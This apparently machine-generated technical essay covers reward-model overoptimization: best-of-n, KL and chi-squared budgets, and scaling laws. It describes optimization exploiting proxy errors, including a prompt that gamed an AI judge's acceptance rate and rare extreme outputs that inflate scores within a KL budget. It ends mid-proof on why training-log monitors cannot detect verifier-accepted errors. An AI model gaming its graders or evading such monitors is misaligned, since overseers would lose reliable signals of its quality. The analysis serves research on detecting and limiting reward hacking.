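# The cost of finding where a proxy stops being trustworthy

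## What it means for a proxy to hold only over a range

In machine learning, a proxy is a measurable score that developers optimize in place of what they want. They may want helpful answers, working programs or sound arguments, but these have no built-in score, so developers optimize something that does, such as the share of tests a program passes or the rating from a scoring model. Ground truth is the best available judgement of the thing itself, such as an expert's verdict, a real outcome or a checked proof. It usually costs far more to obtain than the proxy, which is why people use proxies.

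The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models from human feedback, quotes its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert also gives a more careful and more useful account, in which the true objective tends to improve early in training and get worse later. This implies that a flawed proxy can be worth optimizing for a while, and that someone has to find out when to stop.

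### Proxies and the ways of optimizing them

Developers of language models often use a reward model as a proxy for human preferences. To build one, they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and train a model to give the preferred answers higher scores. The model can then score any number of new answers with no further human effort.

A verifier, such as a test suite, a proof checker, or an AI judge with a written rubric, accepts or rejects an output. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that test suites and AI judges both lose information, because tests cover only part of a specification and a judge's verdict depends on how it interprets the rubric. Wahi describes a production system for identifying defects in which a revised prompt raised the rate at which an AI judge accepted the system's stated reasons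 from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

Optimization starts from the reference policy, which is the model before it is optimized against the proxy. A policy is a model viewed as a rule that gives every possible output a probability for a given prompt. The simplest method, best-of-n, draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores each with the proxy, and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the model unchanged, and n = 1 is equivalent to using the reference policy. Reinforcement learning changes the model over many steps. At each step, the model produces outputs, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

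Optimization pressure is how strongly a developer optimizes for the proxy. It increases with the number of samples in best-of-n sampling and with the number of training steps in reinforcement learning.

### Measuring the distance from the reference policy

Sample counts and training steps are different units, so researchers often measure pressure by its effect on the model's outputs. The usual measure is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). Take an output of the optimized model, work out how many times likelier it is under the optimized model than under the reference policy, and take the natural logarithm of that ratio. The average over everything the optimized model produces is the KL divergence:

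KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

Here π is the optimized model, π₀ is the reference policy, and the sum runs over all outputs y. The unit is the nat. Two identical models are 0 nats apart. A model that draws only from the top tenth of the reference policy's outputs, keeping their relative proportions, is log 10, or about 2.3, nats away. One that draws only from the top hundredth in the same way is about 4.6 nats away.

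For best-of-n the divergence has a simple formula, and the derivation is short. Rank all outputs by proxy score and give each its percentile u, between 0 and 1. A single draw from the reference policy is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1 as n grows. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected outputs gives

KL(best-of-n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

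At n = 1,000 this is 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats. At n = 60,000 it is 11.0 − 1.0, or about 10, so taking 60 times as many samples adds only about four nats. Both sample counts come from an early careful study of the subject, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which chose the form of its curve from data up to 1,000 samples and then tested the curve's predictions at 60,000.

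The formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), though researchers had treated it as exact for years. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However many samples it draws, best-of-n can at most return the good output every time, which puts it log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference policy, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is very close when the same output rarely appears twice among the n samples, which is normal for long pieces of text but less so for one-word answers.

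### The range and its end

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a three-output example that is small enough to follow by hand. For some prompt, a model gives answer A 49% of the time, answer B 49% of the time and answer C 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy is a weighted mix of true quality and a spurious feature which C has in abundance, and it scores the three at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On ordinary samples this proxy looks decent. It ranks A above B, correctly, and those two make up 98% of what the model produces. Applying best-of-n to the example gives these averages:

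| n | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 20 | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Up to n = 4, selection mostly replaces B with A. But C wins whenever it is among the samples, and the chance that it appears grows from 8% at n = 4 to 33% at n = 20 and 87% at n = 100. By n = 20, the developer would do slightly better by taking the first answer.

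The validity range of a proxy is the span of optimization pressure over which raising the proxy also raises true quality. In the example, it runs from n = 1 to n = 4. The validity threshold is the end of that range, where true quality peaks, and overoptimization is any optimization past that point. All three depend on both the proxy and the reference policy. If the model produced C once in a million answers, the same scoring error would do no visible harm until n was very large.

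Real systems show the same pattern. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rises and then falls as n grows. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, finds overoptimization in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in methods that train on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, and in choosing among finished outputs.

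Imperfect proxies can still be useful. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that plain best-of-n is statistically optimal, judged by how often its output beats a competitor's, if n is well tuned. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows more abstractly that a sufficiently capable optimizer will cause catastrophe by optimizing a proxy unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But if the optimizer's capabilities are limited enough, even a proxy that carries little information can beat the uninformed baseline. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law.

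### How many times quality can turn

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which a developer who sees true quality fall between two levels of pressure can conclude that it will not recover at higher pressure. They prove that, for methods that sample outputs and select by proxy score, average true quality under these conditions either moves in one direction throughout as pressure grows or has exactly one turning point.

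The conditions mostly concern how the method shifts probability between outputs. For any two outputs with different proxy scores, more pressure must always improve the odds of the higher-scoring one against the lower-scoring one. The proportional rate at which an output gains or loses probability must also rise with its proxy score, so that at any moment outputs above a single dividing line gain probability and those below it lose probability. Best-of-n satisfies both conditions. Its dividing line sits at percentile e^(−1/n), which is the 37th percentile at n = 1, the 90th at n = 10 and the 99th at n = 100. Each further increase in n therefore favours a thinner slice at the top of the ranking, and it matters more and more whether the proxy is right about that slice.

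The published theorem requires only that true quality be bounded, which is too weak a condition. In one counterexample, an output is worth 1 if its proxy percentile is between 10 and 90 or above 99, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-n, the average is 0.81 at n = 1, 0.82 at n = 2, 0.29 at n = 25 and 0.63 at n = 100, so it goes up, down and up again. The proof fails where it applies a classical theorem about sign changes, because that theorem is about one fixed function and the function in the proof changes with the optimization pressure.

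The result holds if we add the condition that true quality changes direction at most once as proxy scores increase. It may climb and then drop, or drop and then climb. The argument for the climb-then-drop case is as follows.

1. Pick any level c. Along the ranking, quality minus c can change sign at most twice, from negative to positive and back to negative.
2. Best-of-n averages quality with the weights n·uⁿ⁻¹. These weights are "totally positive", a property that strengthens the odds condition from pairs of outputs to larger groups. By a lemma set out in *On Normal Variance-Mean Mixtures* (2011), averaging with such weights cannot add sign changes, and it keeps their order if their number stays the same.
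3. So average quality minus c, as a function of n, also changes sign at most twice and in the same pattern. Because this is true for every c, the average has at most one peak.

The drop-then-climb case follows from the same argument with the signs reversed. Comparing outputs in pairs, as the published conditions do, is not enough for step 2. Derbazi (2025), in *On Preserving or Reversing Higher-Order Unimodality and Convexity by Sign-Regular Kernels*, shows for sequences that this kind of averaging preserves single peaks only if its kernel is totally positive of order three, up to a reversal of sign. Best-of-n's kernel is totally positive of every order, so only the condition about quality needs to be checked.

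Four cases are then possible. If quality rises all the way up the proxy ranking, more pressure brings steady gain. If quality rises over most of the ranking and falls near the top, the result is gain and then loss, and this is the case where a proxy has a validity threshold in the ordinary sense. If the proxy is misleading over most of the ranking but its very highest scores pick out excellent outputs, the result is loss and then gain, which Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking". If quality falls all the way up, any selection does immediate harm and the best n is 1.

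Khalaf and colleagues also offer a shortcut for telling the cases apart, which is to check whether quality is rising or falling at each end of the ranking. The shortcut can mislead for best-of-n, because the slope at the bottom determines what happens as n approaches zero, and n starts at one. If quality climbs from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of the ranking and then declines evenly to 0 at the top, the shortcut predicts that average quality will rise and then fall as n grows. But average quality falls from the start, from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.37 at n = 2 and 0.28 at n = 3.

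In experiments with small trained reward models, Khalaf and colleagues found that true reward sometimes rose and then fell as selection on the proxy grew stronger. Other proxies were so poor that the reference policy was the best choice. They also built an artificial case in which proxy and true reward disagreed only on the top 5% of 60,000 responses. In that case, a tuned, softer form of selection earned 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from about n = 50.

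Whether true quality turns only once affects how much measurement is needed to find the threshold. If it does, a developer who has reliably measured a fall has already passed the only peak. HedgeTune, the tuning algorithm from the same paper, relies on this. If true quality can turn more than once, a measured decline might reverse at higher pressure, and the developer would have to measure there to find out. Nobody can confirm the single turn from proxy scores alone, because the condition concerns true quality.

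### Why noise alone need not cause a fall

Every proxy contains errors, and selection favours the upward ones, but true quality does not have to fall eventually as a result. Wahi gives the plainest example, a proxy equal to true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is perfect, so best-of-n never causes a systematic decline.

Random error is the more interesting case. Let the proxy be true quality X plus noise Z, where X and Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues derive the true quality to expect from an output whose proxy score is s:

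E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from true quality. If quality and noise vary equally, it is one half, and each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true quality. If the noise has nine times the variance, each extra point brings a tenth of a point. The gap between proxy score and true quality therefore widens as the score rises. But because the fraction is always positive, true quality keeps rising too, and there is no threshold to find. True scores did fall in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, who concluded that something other than this kind of noise must have contributed.

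A proxy can stop working at high scores if its error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a proxy equal to true utility plus independent error. When both have light tails and utility has no upper limit, loosening the constraint on optimization increases true utility without limit. When the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than utility's, selecting for ever higher proxy scores brings true utility back to the level of the reference policy, but not below it. This happens because a very high score can come from high utility or from a large error, and with heavy-tailed error, the large error is far more likely. The selected outputs therefore have ordinary utility and very large errors.

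The other candidate is error that depends on the output, particularly error in the outputs that selection favours. Answer C in the three-output example has this kind of error. Gao and colleagues suggest a realistic case in which longer answers in the training data are better, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to longer answers. Selection then favours answers longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. Such errors can take quality well below its starting point, because the feature that raises the score can make the output worse.

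For reward models, the second explanation looks stronger. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were largely consistent with light tails, which suggests but does not prove that the errors have light tails too. Independent light-tailed error would not produce the observed falls, so they attribute the falls to dependence between error and quality. They accept that better search methods might still find heavy tails, or that the models behind Gao and colleagues' results might have had them. They also warn that other kinds of proxy may behave differently, because heavy-tailed quantities are common in the world.

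The average size of a proxy's errors does not determine whether it has a threshold, or where. That depends on its errors on outputs that the reference policy seldom produces but optimization makes common. The threshold can't be detected from the proxy's own score, which in the three-output example kept rising, from 0.613 at the threshold to 0.637 at n = 100, while true quality fell by almost half. Finding it requires a better judge than the proxy to assess outputs at several levels of optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues found this too expensive to do with people, because detecting small differences in quality takes many human labels and tracing a curve takes many such measurements. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges. If even a study designed to observe the turn could not afford human ground truth, it is unclear who or what could reveal the turn in ordinary use,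 or how much that would cost.

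## KL budgets

Developers most often keep a model inside its proxy's validity range by limiting how far the model may move from the reference policy. They usually build and check a proxy on outputs like the reference policy's own, so they have more reason to trust its scores on those outputs than on ones the reference policy almost never produces. A KL budget sets the limit in nats of KL divergence, and the hard part is choosing how many to allow.

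### Caps and penalties

A KL cap is a hard limit K. Among all policies within K nats of the reference policy, the developer looks for the one with the highest average proxy score:

maximize E[r] subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ K

Here r is the proxy score, averaged over the outputs of π. Best-of-n has a cap built in, because its divergence cannot exceed log n − (n − 1)/n. In reinforcement learning, developers more often use a KL penalty, which charges the model for distance:

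maximize E[r] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The coefficient λ is the number of points subtracted from the proxy score for each nat of divergence. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) calls the solution the tilted policy. It multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp(r/λ), where r is the output's proxy score, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If λ is 0.1 and one output scores 0.2 more than another, tilting multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e², or about 7.4. A lower λ moves the model further from the reference. Each λ leads to some divergence, so setting a penalty is equivalent to capping the divergence at that value. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust λ during training to hold the divergence near a target.

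Neither method includes a way to choose K or λ. Neither formula includes true quality, and the best available proxy score can only go up as K rises or λ falls. The right λ also depends on the proxy's arbitrary scale. If a developer multiplies every score by ten, the same λ allows far more movement away from the reference distribution, even though the ranking of outputs is unchanged.

General theory helps only a little. Wahi uses a standard inequality to show that if the proxy's error always lies within a range of width M, moving the policy d nats changes the average error by at most M·√(d/2). At 2 nats this limit reaches M, which is already the most the average error could change under any policy. The bound therefore adds no information for budgets of 2 nats or more, and the budget has to be set by measurement.

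Developers also control only an approximation of the KL divergence. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, point out that training systems estimate the divergence from sampled outputs and often clip each output's log ratio to keep training stable. Clipping undercounts the outputs that the model has moved furthest towards. For example, an output that has become a million times more likely has a log ratio of 13.8, but it counts as 5 if log ratios are clipped at 5.

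### Measuring the whole curve

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a larger reward model, which served as a gold evaluator, a stronger and more expensive evaluator that stands in for ground truth. This gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They set the reference policy's average gold score to zero and used the standard deviation of gold scores as the unit.

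The results are simplest in terms of d = √KL. Two curves fitted the gain in gold score:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α reflects how fast quality rises with distance, and β how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The second curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably inaccurate very close to the reference policy. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

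Each curve's validity threshold is the point where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β. (By the formula, α/2β is the value of d at the maximum, though a caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β·exp(α/β − 1).

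The exponential makes the second threshold much harder to estimate. Suppose α/β is 3, which puts the reinforcement learning peak at e⁴, or about 55 nats. If a developer overestimates the ratio by 10%, the predicted peak rises to 99 nats. The same mistake with the best-of-n curve would raise the predicted peak by only 21%.

The curves may still reduce the amount of ground truth needed. The best-of-n curve held when tested at n = 60,000, far beyond the data used to fit it, so a developer might measure quality at low pressure, where sampling takes little compute, and calculate where the peak will be. The constants also changed smoothly with proxy size, so measurements on small proxies gave some guide to larger ones. β fell as proxies grew, and for reinforcement learning α hardly changed. Gao and colleagues warn that these laws may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy,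 which theirs could not.

They also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with one of 6 billion parameters, using the same proxy. The larger model started out better and improved less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that a developer could find a budget on a small model and reuse it for a larger one, although two sizes are weak evidence.

A KL penalty brought no extra benefit in their experiments. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but the gold score depended only on the divergence. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have. They add that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

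### An illustrative curve

For example, with the invented constants α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the gain is d(0.6 − 0.1d), or 0.9 − 0.1(d − 3)². It peaks at 0.9 when d = 3, or 9 nats.

| KL (nats) | d | n needed, by the formula | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 147 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0.8 |

The gain falls back to zero at 36 nats, but the curve is flat around the peak. A developer who stops at 4 nats gets 89% of the possible gain with 147 samples. Continuing to the peak takes 150 times as many samples and adds another 0.1 to the gain. An overcautious budget therefore loses little here. The flatness also makes the peak hard to locate, because the developer has to distinguish between very similar levels of quality.

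### Methods without a separate reward model

Developers can also train a language model directly on preference comparisons, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimization, or DPO. The language model acts as its own reward model, and a coefficient like λ sets how far it should move from its starting point.

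Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on a summarization task. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven values of the KL coefficient, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. With wide budgets, models often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

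Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well. The results therefore support a peak in d but don't determine the exact form of the curve.

Model size mattered more here. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no overoptimization under IPO. This is likely because the model also serves as the proxy, so a larger model is a better proxy.

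An example from Rafailov and colleagues shows how models trained with these methods can drift. Suppose one labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2, another prefers 2 to 1, and nobody has compared answer 3 with anything. DPO's training loss depends only on the relative probabilities of answers 1 and 2. A model that gives each of them a probability of one half minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives them equal, tiny probabilities and puts nearly everything on answer 3, because the comparisons don't constrain answers that nobody has compared.

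### How labels limit the budget

A better-trained proxy should support a larger budget. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that above that number, more data raised gold scores. But they found no simple formula linking the number of comparisons to α and β.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows in proportion to

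√min(log M, K)

Their model has a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool suitable. Labellers compare M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompts to come. A policy then sees the labels and the suitable responses, and picks one. However it uses the labels, its average gain over a policy that ignores rewards satisfies

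gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part with K holds because a policy within K nats of one that ignores rewards can raise a normally distributed reward's mean by at most σ√(2K), even with perfect information. This matches the early rise in proportion to √KL that Gao and colleagues observed.

The term with M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt, and the labels give no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so the gain grows no faster than the square root of log(2pM).

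Once K passes log(pM), more divergence brings no gain in this model. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend setting the budget in proportion to log(pM). According to the upper bound, each additional nat takes about e (2.7) times as many labels. If 100,000 comparisons support a budget of 9 nats, 10 nats would take about 272,000 comparisons and 12 nats about 2 million. Going from 9 nats to 10 would raise the achievable gain by about 5%.

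Each extra nat of KL budget may require more labels than the bound implies. To prove that a policy can come close to the bound, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair. This construction supports a budget of log(p√(2M)), which grows half as fast as the bound, so each extra nat takes e² (about 7.4) times as many labels. The proofs don't settle where the true factor lies between e and e².

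The rule also does not set the starting level, which depends on the fraction p, a stylized measure of how far labels from one prompt help with another. A developer cannot determine p from a dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, the recommended budget is 8.0 nats if p is 1% and 5.7 nats if p is 0.1%. A developer therefore still needs ground truth to locate the threshold for one dataset, but can then use the rule to estimate how the threshold will move as the dataset grows.

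The model also doesn't explain why quality falls, because the proxy in its proofs scores each response by its expected true reward given the labels. Optimizing this score never lowers true quality on average, so the gain levels off. Real reward models have errors that this ideal proxy lacks.

#### The experimental test

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. For evaluation, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they then calculated the average gold score of best-of-n at many values of n and recorded the highest as the proxy's peak.

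For the smallest proxy, trained on exact gold preferences, a curve in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The √log M curve also fit closely for the larger proxies, at 98.9% and 97.2%, and when exponential tilting replaced best-of-n. It fit slightly less well, at 94.7% to 96.3%, when random noise had changed about a third of the labels.

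Plain log M did almost as well. It accounted for 99.0% in the first case, and for the smallest proxy with noisy labels it did slightly better than √log M, at 95.4% against 95.1%. The two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, over the whole range of the experiment. The results firmly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't establish that √log M is the right form rather than log M.

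These fits concern the height of the peak, while the advice on where to set K relies on the theory. The experiment could not have revealed a peak beyond 8 nats, because n stopped at 8,192. Aouad and colleagues did not test human preferences or train a policy by reinforcement learning. They located every peak with gold scores. Scoring 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts takes more than a million gold evaluations, over three times the number of comparisons in their largest training set.

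#### Collecting labels in rounds

The logarithmic law assumes that labellers choose all their pairs in advance. Gao and colleagues consider what might happen if a developer instead optimizes in k rounds, collecting fresh comparisons from the current model and training a new proxy each time. If α and β are the same in every round and the distances d add up, the curve for reinforcement learning becomes

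R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The formula peaks at k·exp(α/β − 1), so k rounds multiply the threshold in nats by k², and two rounds would quadruple the budget. Under the rule of Aouad and colleagues, doubling the labels in a single batch adds at most 0.7 nats. Gao and colleagues did not test the assumptions behind their formula, and they expect it to fail when rounds become very short. Even so, the contrast suggests that labels extend the budget much more when they cover outputs the model has only recently begun to produce.

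### Why a budget does not carry over to another optimizer

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve quality and to overoptimize. In best-of-n, the divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, targeted change can alter the model's behaviour a great deal and add very little divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. The two methods looked more alike in plots of gold scores against proxy scores.

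Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs that is small enough to calculate exactly.

| Output | Reference probability | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs. Wahi optimizes against it by best-of-n, by exponential tilting, and by a restricted kind of tilting that stands in for editing a prompt. The restricted method can shift probability only along one fixed direction, broadly from a towards e. At nearly equal divergence, the three methods give these results:

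| Method | KL (nats) | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| Best-of-9 | 1.21 | 0.793 | 0.678 |
| Exponential tilting | 1.22 | 0.797 | 0.666 |
| Restricted tilting | 1.22 | 0.792 | 0.603 |

Best-of-9 and restricted tilting have almost the same KL divergence from the reference policy and almost the same proxy score, but their true quality differs by 0.075. Restricted tilting produces output e 11% of the time, compared with 4% for best-of-9, a difference that cannot be detected from the KL divergence or the proxy score.

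The choice of proxy makes an even bigger difference. Proxy B overrates output a, which is worthless and already makes up half of what the model produces. Under this proxy, best-of-2 lowers true quality from 0.31 to 0.18 at a distance of only 0.17 nats. A model that produces nothing but a is log 2, or 0.69, nats away. A cap of 1 nat would be slightly too strict for proxy A but would permit total failure under proxy B. A KL budget is valid only for the proxy, reference policy and optimizer that the developer used to measure it.

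### When a small divergence allows a large error

Using a KL limit relies on the assumption that a policy close to the reference policy cannot exploit the proxy very much. Kwa and colleagues prove that this assumption fails when proxy scores have heavy tails. In that case, for any target proxy score and any positive KL budget, some policy within the budget reaches the target on average.

A policy can raise its average proxy score with little KL divergence by producing extreme outputs very rarely. Suppose that, under the reference policy, the proxy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A new policy produces outputs with errors above 10,000 once in every thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves as before. The reference policy would produce such outputs once in a trillion attempts, so the new policy makes them a billion times more likely. They add 0.001 × log(10⁹), or about 0.02 nats, to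 the KL divergence. The average proxy score rises by at least 10 points, although 99.9% of the outputs are no better than before. Even rarer and more extreme outputs would produce the same rise with less KL divergence.

The trick doesn't work when the tail is light. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), the same 10-point rise would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats, because extreme errors would be so rare that making them even slightly common would use up the budget.

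These proofs show that bad policies exist within the budget, but not whether training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a cap on the divergence or a target for it would probably end with true quality near the reference level. They reason from a toy model in which an optimizer can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how severely. Once the exploits are severe enough, the optimizer loses little by giving up quality in its ordinary answers to free some of the budget for exploits.

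They found little sign of this danger when they searched for token sequences with unusually high scores under an open reward model. The best sequence was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Developers can also prevent the problem by capping the score, but this has a drawback where true rewards are heavy-tailed. Capped rewards would give a trading system, for instance, no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

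### Limiting chi-squared divergence instead

The weakness of KL is that it counts the logarithm of how much likelier an output has become. Chi-squared divergence counts the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E[ π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 ]

with the average again over the outputs of π. In the heavy-tailed example, outputs that became a billion times likelier and appeared once in a thousand attempts added 0.02 nats to the KL divergence. They add about a million to the chi-squared divergence, so any reasonable limit would exclude that policy.

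Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for this measure. Let r now stand for the correlation between proxy score and true quality on the reference policy's outputs, and measure each gain in standard deviations on those outputs. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

This holds because any proxy splits into a part proportional to true quality and a remainder uncorrelated with true quality on the reference policy's outputs. A policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ² times its standard deviation. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from true quality.

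The three-output example from the first section shows how close the guarantee can be. Its correlation is 0.88.

| n | Guaranteed change in true quality, at least | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.078 | +0.101 |
| 20 | −0.009 | −0.009 |
| 100 | −0.299 | −0.277 |

The theorem also suggests how large the penalty should be, which the theory of KL penalties does not. The developer should subtract from the proxy score the product of √χ², √(1 − r²) and the standard deviation of proxy scores. Only r requires ground truth, and the developer can estimate it from ordinary outputs of the reference policy.

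However, r depends on rare outputs. In the example, answer C makes up 2% of the outputs, so a sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none. In that case the developer would estimate a correlation of 1, because the proxy agrees perfectly with true quality on the other two answers. They would then set the penalty to zero, which removes the limit. To have a good chance of seeing an error that appears once in a million outputs, the developer would need to check hundreds of thousands.

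Tang and colleagues also arrive at the χ² divergence, using a different argument. They show that a reward model's average error under a new policy is at most √(1 + χ²) times its root-mean-square error on its training data. For best-of-n on outputs that rarely repeat, 1 + χ² is n²/(2n − 1). At n = 100, the average error can therefore be up to about seven times the root-mean-square training error, although the KL divergence is only 3.6 nats.

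For language models, the chi-squared penalty's advantage over KL has been modest in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference policy scored 16.37 on true reward, and unrestricted optimization scored 9.16. With the best coefficient for each, a KL penalty reached 16.81 and a chi-squared penalty 16.94. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation across repeated KL runs, which was 0.27, compared with 0.07 for chi-squared runs. They chose the best coefficients by looking at true reward, so they still used the large model to set the limit, even though they had a theoretical value to start from.

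The difference is larger for systems that act over many steps, where small changes to each action can add up to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in a simulator where a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes and the proxy puts too much weight on insulin's cost. The reference policy scored −72.6 (in thousands) on true reward, and unrestricted optimization of the proxy scored −599. A KL penalty on individual actions gave −73.4, no better than the reference policy, because slightly smaller doses gradually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. A chi-squared penalty on the combinations of situations and actions that the policy reached gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward.

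## Why the proxy's own scores cannot show where it fails

Every way of setting a KL budget in the previous section used ground truth or a gold evaluator at some point. Watching the proxy's scores during optimization and stopping when something looks wrong can't replace them in general, though it would take much less work. The three-output example shows why. Suppose answer C's true quality is 1.0 instead of 0.4, while the proxy's scores stay the same.

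| n | Average proxy score | True quality if C is worth 0.4 | True quality if C is worth 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 0.890 |
| 20 | 0.627 | 0.734 | 0.933 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 | 0.987 |

The proxy scores are the same whether C is worth 0.4 or 1.0, but the best stopping point is different. The developer should stop at about n = 4 if C is worth 0.4, and keep going until the compute runs out if it is worth 1.0.

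*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of this for training. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model learns from a verifier's verdicts on its answers.

### Two correctness rules, one training record

The verifier in this setup gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. It accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, called accepted errors. The training record holds everything a developer could log without checking correctness: prompts, answers, verdicts, and the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step. A monitor is any procedure that reads this record and reports on accepted errors.

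A correctness rule labels every possible answer as correct or wrong. It is compatible with the verifier if it never labels a rejected answer correct. A short proof shows that no monitor can reliably detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

1. Take two compatible rules. Under rule 1, every accepted answer is correct. Under rule 2, some of the accepted answers that the model produces are wrong.
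2. Imagine one training run under each rule, with the same initial model and the same random choices. The two records start out identical.
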